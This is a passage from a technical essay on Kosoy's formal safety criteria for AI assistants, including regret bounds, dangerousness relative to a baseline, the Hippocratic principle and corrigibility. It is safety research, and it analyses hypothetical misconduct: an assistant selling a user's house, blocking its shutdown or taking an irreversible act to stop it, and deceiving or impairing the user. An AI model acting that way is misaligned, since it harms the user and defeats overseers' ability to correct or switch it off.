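Robust models rule out some of these failures. If a true hypothesis allows nature to produce the sequence that triggers the failure, and this is the most harmful option it allows, the failure would show up as regret. But the protection disappears if producing the sequence requires outcomes better than the hypothesis's worst case.

Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects the worst from everything it can't model. When the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, it has gained more than its hypotheses led it to expect. The theorem then no longer rules out any action, including touching the stove. The same can happen with the user who approves of briefings at 0.9 when the only hypothesis on the list has a floor of 0.6. After 6,667 days of briefing, the assistant has earned the 6,000 points guaranteed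 for 10,000 days. It could then annoy the user every day for the remaining nine years without violating the bound.

An obvious fix is a hypothesis that limits how good or bad the unexplained part of the world is on average. Matolcsi doubts that this works, because someone has to choose the period for the average. If the period is 30 days, a world whose good and bad spells keep getting longer will violate the hypothesis. If it is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis might be that a stove burns the agent for the first half of its life and then produces gold, and the agent would have to be burned for half its life to test that.

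Kosoy replied that an agent may need to touch the stove to find out whether doing so is ever useful, much as early chemists did things that looked foolish. She agreed that the regret bound alone does not rule out pointless burns. But a natural algorithm would pick a plausible hypothesis and follow the best policy under it, so it would touch the stove only if that policy included doing so. She also proposed a stronger criterion, that the agent must converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the world. She withdrew it after noticing that two hypotheses can both be true without sharing an optimal policy.

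The later papers answer part of this criticism. Matolcsi's proof for bandits showed only that average regret eventually vanishes, while the later papers give explicit rates and, for one family of problems, a polynomial-time algorithm. Unexpected good fortune is less of a problem when the list includes higher floors, or when the comparator is the worst behaviour the user actually showed. Neither remedy helps with the user who drops to 0.6 on one day in ten, because an assistant may still waste everything the user gives above 0.6.

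Matolcsi also doubted whether any list of constraints could be detailed enough to describe the world and still small enough for an agent to use. Kosoy thinks it is natural to assume that such a list exists, partly because fairly simple deep-learning methods already work across many fields. The new theorems assume the list is given, and nobody has yet written one for a real user.

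## Keeping harm bounded when no model of the user fits

Nobody has written a list of true constraints for a real user, so a designer has to plan for the case where all of the assistant's hypotheses about its user are false. Kosoy's regret bound guarantees nothing in that case. A weak assistant with a poor model may do little damage, and a very capable one could presumably model the user well enough to know what they object to. Kosoy worries about an assistant between the two, which is capable enough to do more damage but not to model the user that well.

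For example, an assistant might have correctly learned that its user wants more savings and less housework. Selling the user's house would serve both goals. An assistant with access to the user's accounts and signature could arrange the sale long before it could predict how the user would feel about it.

### A second criterion

Kosoy's second criterion, which supplements the regret bound, requires the assistant to avoid catastrophic failure in every reality that meets a few basic assumptions, such as:

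- The baseline policy, a known way of acting such as doing nothing or imitating a person, is fairly safe.
- Most questions the assistant could ask are fairly safe.
- The user's beliefs do not change too fast.

None of these requires the user to match one of the assistant's hypotheses. The tradeoff is that the criterion does not require the assistant to become good at serving the user, because no learner could guarantee that in every such reality.

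To define failure, Kosoy picks an event S that the assistant could observe, such as the arrival of a better assistant. The S-dangerousness of a learning algorithm is

(expected utility of following the baseline until S and acting optimally afterwards) − (expected utility of following the learner until S and acting optimally afterwards)

where "optimally" means optimally by the user's own beliefs. Suppose S happens after five days, and the baseline earns 1 a day and leaves the user with opportunities worth 10.

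| Policy before S | Earned before S | Value left after S | Total | Dangerousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Learner that does no damage | 10 | 10 | 20 | −5 |
| Learner that does some damage | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Learner that does more damage | 10 | 2 | 12 | 3 |

If the dangerousness is zero or negative, the learner does no worse than the baseline. A learner may therefore use up some of the user's opportunities, but only if it gives the user at least as much in exchange.

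The event S is there to protect opportunities that neither policy would use. Suppose the learner throws out a box of old letters that nobody can read and rents out the space, which raises its earnings from 1 to 1.2 a day. If we compared the two policies without a switch at S, the learner would always look better. But a later assistant might decipher the letters, which would then be worth 10 to the user. If that assistant arrives after five days, the baseline's total is 5 + 10 = 15 and the learner's is 6, so the dangerousness is 9.

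Kosoy wants a bound for every S, which is much stricter than a bound for one. Suppose the learner that earns 2 a day and leaves 5 does all the damage on the first day. If S happens after two days instead of five, the learner's total is 4 + 5 = 9 and the baseline's is 2 + 10 = 12, so the learner's dangerousness is 3. Requiring the bound for every S therefore prevents a learner from doing harm now and making up for it later.

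### Scoring each day by that day's beliefs

So far we have assumed that the user's beliefs and preferences are consistent over time. To cover a fickle user, Kosoy rewrites dangerousness as the expected sum of daily errors from the start until S. Each day's error is the value of continuing with the baseline, minus the value of taking the learner's action today and returning to the baseline tomorrow. This is a Bellman error measured against the baseline instead of the best available action, so it can be negative.

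The most damaging learner in the table uses up 8 of the later value in five days, or 1.6 a day if spread evenly. It also earns 1 more than the baseline each day, so its daily error is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. Over five days, this adds up to the dangerousness of 3.

For a user who changes their mind, the assistant calculates each error using the beliefs and preferences the user has at that moment. Suppose that after three days the user comes to care half as much about what the learner is using up. The error on each of the last two days is then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the total is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. Using the first three days' beliefs throughout would give a total of 3, and using the last two days' beliefs throughout would give −1. As in Kosoy's regret, the sum combines losses that the user measured by different standards.

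### Acting only on confirmed answers

Kosoy thinks an assistant can have both a reasonable bound on dangerousness for every S and a reasonable regret bound. Her argument starts from the sampling guarantee that an assistant can learn its error rate without any prior by testing its predictions on randomly drawn questions. The assistant leaves the baseline only for actions that these tested predictions show to be safe. If none of its models predicts the user's answers, it keeps to the baseline, which doesn't help the user but does no harm.

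In a simple version, the assistant draws proposals at random from a fixed distribution and keeps those it predicts the user would call an improvement on the baseline. A correct prediction gains 1 and a wrong one loses at most L. If the error rate among the kept proposals is at most ε, carrying out one at random gains at least (1 − ε) − εL on average. In a test of 1,000 kept proposals, 40 predictions were wrong, which gave a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.079 on the error rate, so the assistant can act if L is below about 11.7. If the loss has no limit, no sample is large enough to justify acting.

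This permission expires quickly even if the user changes slowly. If up to 0.5% of the user's answers change each day, the upper bound on ε rises by 0.005 a day. With L = 10, ε must be below 1/11, or about 0.091. The test is therefore valid for two days, and on the third the assistant has to test again or return to the baseline.

A user who will answer only ten questions a day never gives the assistant enough recent evidence for such proposals. Even if the assistant predicted every answer correctly, its margin could reach at most 0.134 at that rate, which allows a possible loss of at most 6.5 times the gain. This limit rises to about 15 times the gain at 100 questions a day and about 36 times at 1,000.

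The bound covers users whose changes of mind follow no pattern, provided the changes are gradual. It does not cover a user who revises most of their opinions overnight, because that violates the third basic assumption. The tests also limit only the average error, so the assistant can still be wrong about a proposal that would ruin the user.

### When a rebuttal would change the answer

A harder problem is that the assistant can't prove from experience that no rebuttal would change an answer. Kosoy concluded that the bound on dangerousness looks infeasible if the dialogic scheme needs debate to keep its explanations honest.

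Suppose the user agrees to sell their second car. The assistant tries 1,000 randomly chosen objections, and the user never wavers. If one objection in 10,000 would change their mind (their daughter is counting on the car, say), there is a 90% chance that the test missed every such objection. Random sampling shows how the user responds to typical objections, but a debater looks for one that works, so the outcome of a debate depends on the most persuasive objection.

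A designer could drop debate and count the user's first answer as final. The sampling argument would then hold, but the assistant would lose its defence against misleading explanations.

Kosoy's quantilized debate suggests a middle course. Instead of searching for the most effective statement, the debaters pick at random from the better part of a trusted distribution, such as the things human debaters say. If one in 10,000 trusted objections would change the answer and a debater picks from the top 1%, each objection it picks has at most a 1% chance of changing the answer. Kosoy designed this to keep out statements that would overwhelm a person's reasoning, not to repair the dangerousness bound. It would also exclude most of the rare objections that a user would be grateful for, including the one about the daughter.

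### When the baseline itself is unsafe

Dangerousness compares the learner with the baseline, so a bad baseline gives a weak guarantee. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an assistant that orders a user's medicine. If the prescription lapses under the baseline, a learner that also lets it lapse has a dangerousness of zero.

Limiting harm relative to a default policy is more useful than setting an absolute limit when some harm is already unavoidable. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker study learned control, where designers often penalise an agent for breaking a safety constraint. It is unclear how large the penalty should be if the agent starts in a situation where it may be unable to avoid breaking the constraint. They instead limit how much more harm a learned policy does than a default safe policy. A vehicle that is already skidding into a barrier then incurs no penalty for a collision that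 would also have happened under the default policy.

If the assistant's baseline is to imitate a careful person rather than to do nothing, it has to learn what that person would do. Suppose it has watched someone in 98 similar situations and they have never signed a contract unread. By Laplace's rule of succession, the assistant gives a probability of 1/100 to their doing so next time, even if they never would. An assistant that quantilizes at 1% may make any action up to 100 times as likely as it is under the learned baseline, so it could sign contracts unread every time without breaking its limit.

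*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about a penalty commonly used to keep a learning agent close to a trusted policy, which grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. The paper explains that this penalty is used to keep the agents behind leading language models close to a "base policy" that only predicts. If that base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted agent would do, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced learner.

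Cohen and colleagues propose a theoretical alternative, "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Read literally, this forbids any action the trusted person might refuse. If 98 observations included no case of signing something unread, the assistant would therefore have a reason never to do it. It would also give up many harmless actions that it hasn't seen.

A safe baseline may be far from what the user wants. Kosoy's research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), includes a plan for moving beyond it step by step. The agent starts with actions it knows to be safe. Taking them may reveal more safe actions, which may reveal others. For example, an assistant that orders meals for a user with allergies could start with three dishes the user has eaten before. It might learn from the ingredient lists on those orders that five more dishes are safe, and then from their lists that others are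 too.

This plan is compared with the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe. A dish with an unfamiliar ingredient may never be one of them, however much the user would have liked it. Kosoy adds that when the agent considers a rich set of hypotheses, it can establish safety only approximately. If it sometimes tries risky actions, probably no kind of optimality can be guaranteed.

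### The Hippocratic principle

In March 2021 Kosoy proposed a similar criterion, the Hippocratic principle. It requires that the assistant not make things worse than if the user had acted alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. The motivation is that someone who has a Hippocratic system can either run it or keep thinking about better designs, and by their own judgment running it is at least as good.

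In the formal version, the assistant and the user share one set of controls, and the assistant decides at each moment who acts. A "universe" is a complete hypothesis about the world and the user. For every event T at which we might measure the result,

average over universes of max(0, value at T if the user acts alone − value at T if the assistant is in charge) ≤ ε

where the assistant's prior supplies the weights and ε is small. Because of the maximum, gains in one universe cannot offset losses in another. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the assistant improves matters by 5 in one and worsens them by 3 in the other. It does good on average, but its score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it fails the test if ε is 0.1.

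This principle is weaker than the dangerousness criterion in one respect, because it averages over universes. If the assistant destroys 50 units of value in a universe with a prior probability of 0.001, that adds only 0.05 to the score. The dangerousness bound has to hold even in that universe, provided the universe meets the basic assumptions.

An assistant can satisfy the principle trivially by always letting the user act. To show that it can do better, Kosoy described a protocol for a task that either succeeds or fails. The user regularly reports a timeline, meaning how likely they are to succeed or fail within the next hour, day or month if they continue alone. The assistant learns how the user works and what they tend to report. Then it takes over for a short time:

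1. It draws several plans for the next hour from its model of what the user might do.
2. It follows the plan that should lead to the most hopeful report at the end of the hour.
3. It repeats the process from the new situation.

A hopeful report might be false because the plan deceived or impaired the user. Kosoy counts this as failure, and the timeline limits its probability. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* gives an example in which the user believes the chance of failing within the hour is at most 1%. If the user is right, the best of five plans has at most a 5% chance of being disastrous.

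Suppose the user's chance of eventual success is 30%. The assistant's hour is worth the risk if it raises that chance to at least 0.30/0.95 = 31.6% in the other 95% of cases. The short horizon is essential because a user's expectation of a 70% chance of eventual failure doesn't usefully limit the risk in five draws. The steps also can't continue indefinitely at this level of risk, because if each one only just breaks even, the user's chance of success would have to exceed 100% after 24 steps.

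One commenter objected that the assistant could improve matters only by passing through situations that the user recognises as good, whereas chess programs win partly by making moves that people think are bad. Kosoy agreed that such an assistant would play worse chess than an unrestricted program. It would still play much better than its user, by repeatedly reaching good positions that the user could have reached only with luck.

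The protocol is less suited to a fickle user than the dangerousness criterion is. It assumes that the assistant can learn a good model of the user's behaviour and reports, and that the user judges the near future accurately. If a good lunch makes a user more hopeful about everything, plans that include lunch will lead to better reports. The quantilization doesn't exclude such plans because they are not rare, and the timeline doesn't exclude them because the user doesn't think of them as failures.

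### Shutting the assistant down

Both criteria are relevant to corrigibility, which usually means that an AI system does not resist when its designers try to change it or switch it off. Suppose a user tries to shut the assistant down and believes that each extra day of operation does them 1 unit of harm. The assistant could comply, block the shutdown without doing lasting damage, or do something irreversible that makes the user stop trying. If complying is the baseline and the irreversible act would do the user 10 units of harm, then blocking for d days has a dangerousness of d, and the irreversible act has a dangerousness of at least 10. With a limit of 0.5, the assistant could block the shutdown for at most half a day.

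*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* expresses suspicion of indirect arguments of this kind, in which a designer proves that the assistant scores well on some objective and infers that it will not seize its off-switch. The inference depends on the assistant knowing what the user believes about the shutdown. If the assistant wrongly thinks the user would regret the shutdown, blocking the shutdown looks harmless to it.

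Designers want to be able to correct a system because they may have built it wrongly, but the same mistakes could make it unwilling to accept correction. Kosoy therefore regards corrigibility as well defined only once the designer specifies which parts of the system are free of error. For the Hippocratic principle, the error-free part is some reliable information about the user's behaviour and preferences. Even if this information is incomplete, the assistant has no reason to resist an upgrade unless it can be highly confident that resisting is harmless.

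Kosoy also suggested a safeguard for the case where the basic assumptions are false. The designer gives a small prior probability to a universe in which every other assumption is wrong and shutting down immediately is far better than anything else. The user can confirm this by answering a question that needs no explanation. The assistant shuts down as soon as it assigns a high enough probability to the user ever saying yes without being manipulated. This does not help if the user would say yes only after a catastrophe. Kosoy presents it as reinforcement for a system that is already nearly safe.

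A proven limit on dangerousness would also let designers use methods they do not understand. The assistant could attach a formal certificate to each action, proving that the action keeps within the limit, and a simple program could check it. The designer would have to trust the checker but not whatever produced the action or the certificate. (A separate defence would be necessary against harm that the untrusted program might do just by running, for instance by exploiting a fault in the computer.)

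### Attainable utility preservation

A commenter on Kosoy's proposal thought it was close or even identical to attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Either approach would penalise the agent for destroying the box of letters.

Kosoy replied that attainable utility preservation has some similarity to the dangerousness bound, but is a particular way of modifying Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action. The dangerousness bound is a condition that any algorithm either meets or fails. A designer could prove a regret bound for the modified reward, but that would still be a very different condition from Kosoy's, which formalises only the requirement that running the assistant should not be worse than not running it.

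The two can also treat improvements differently. If an action raises the value of the user's later opportunities from 10 to 14, it lowers the dangerousness by 4. The usual form of attainable utility preservation penalises a change in either direction, so it also penalises an agent for becoming much more able to pursue other goals. This discourages the agent from gathering power, which a dangerousness bound does only if the user's beliefs imply that the power would do harm.

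The Hippocratic principle has been compared to non-obstruction, the idea that switching on an AI system should not leave people less able to achieve whichever of many possible goals they have. Kosoy replied that a Hippocratic system has to be non-obstructive at every moment when someone might consider switching it off, and for every set of goals and beliefs that the user could plausibly have, given what the system knows.

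### Later statements

By 2023 Kosoy had turned to other methods. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she is relatively pessimistic about corrigibility, because she finds the concept unnatural and therefore hard to formalise, but she says the Hippocratic principle, a weak version of it, might be feasible. Her main proposal is an assistant that infers the user's goals from the user's past, before the assistant had any influence, and so has no incentive to change the user. The proposal initially treats the user as a single consistent agent. Kosoy writes that the theory may or may not need to be extended for people with dynamically inconsistent preferences.

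*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates an agent's safety objectives from its task reward and proves that the safety objectives take priority even when the agent estimates them with some error. Suppose the task reward is at most 5 and each unit of safety has a weight of 100. A safety difference of 0.1 then counts for 10. If the agent underestimates that difference by 0.04, it still counts for 6, which is more than any possible gain on the task.

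The remaining difficulty is learning accurate estimates of the safety objectives, which depends on how well the training data cover the situations that matter. For an assistant serving a user whose beliefs change, those data are the user's own answers, some of which will be out of date.
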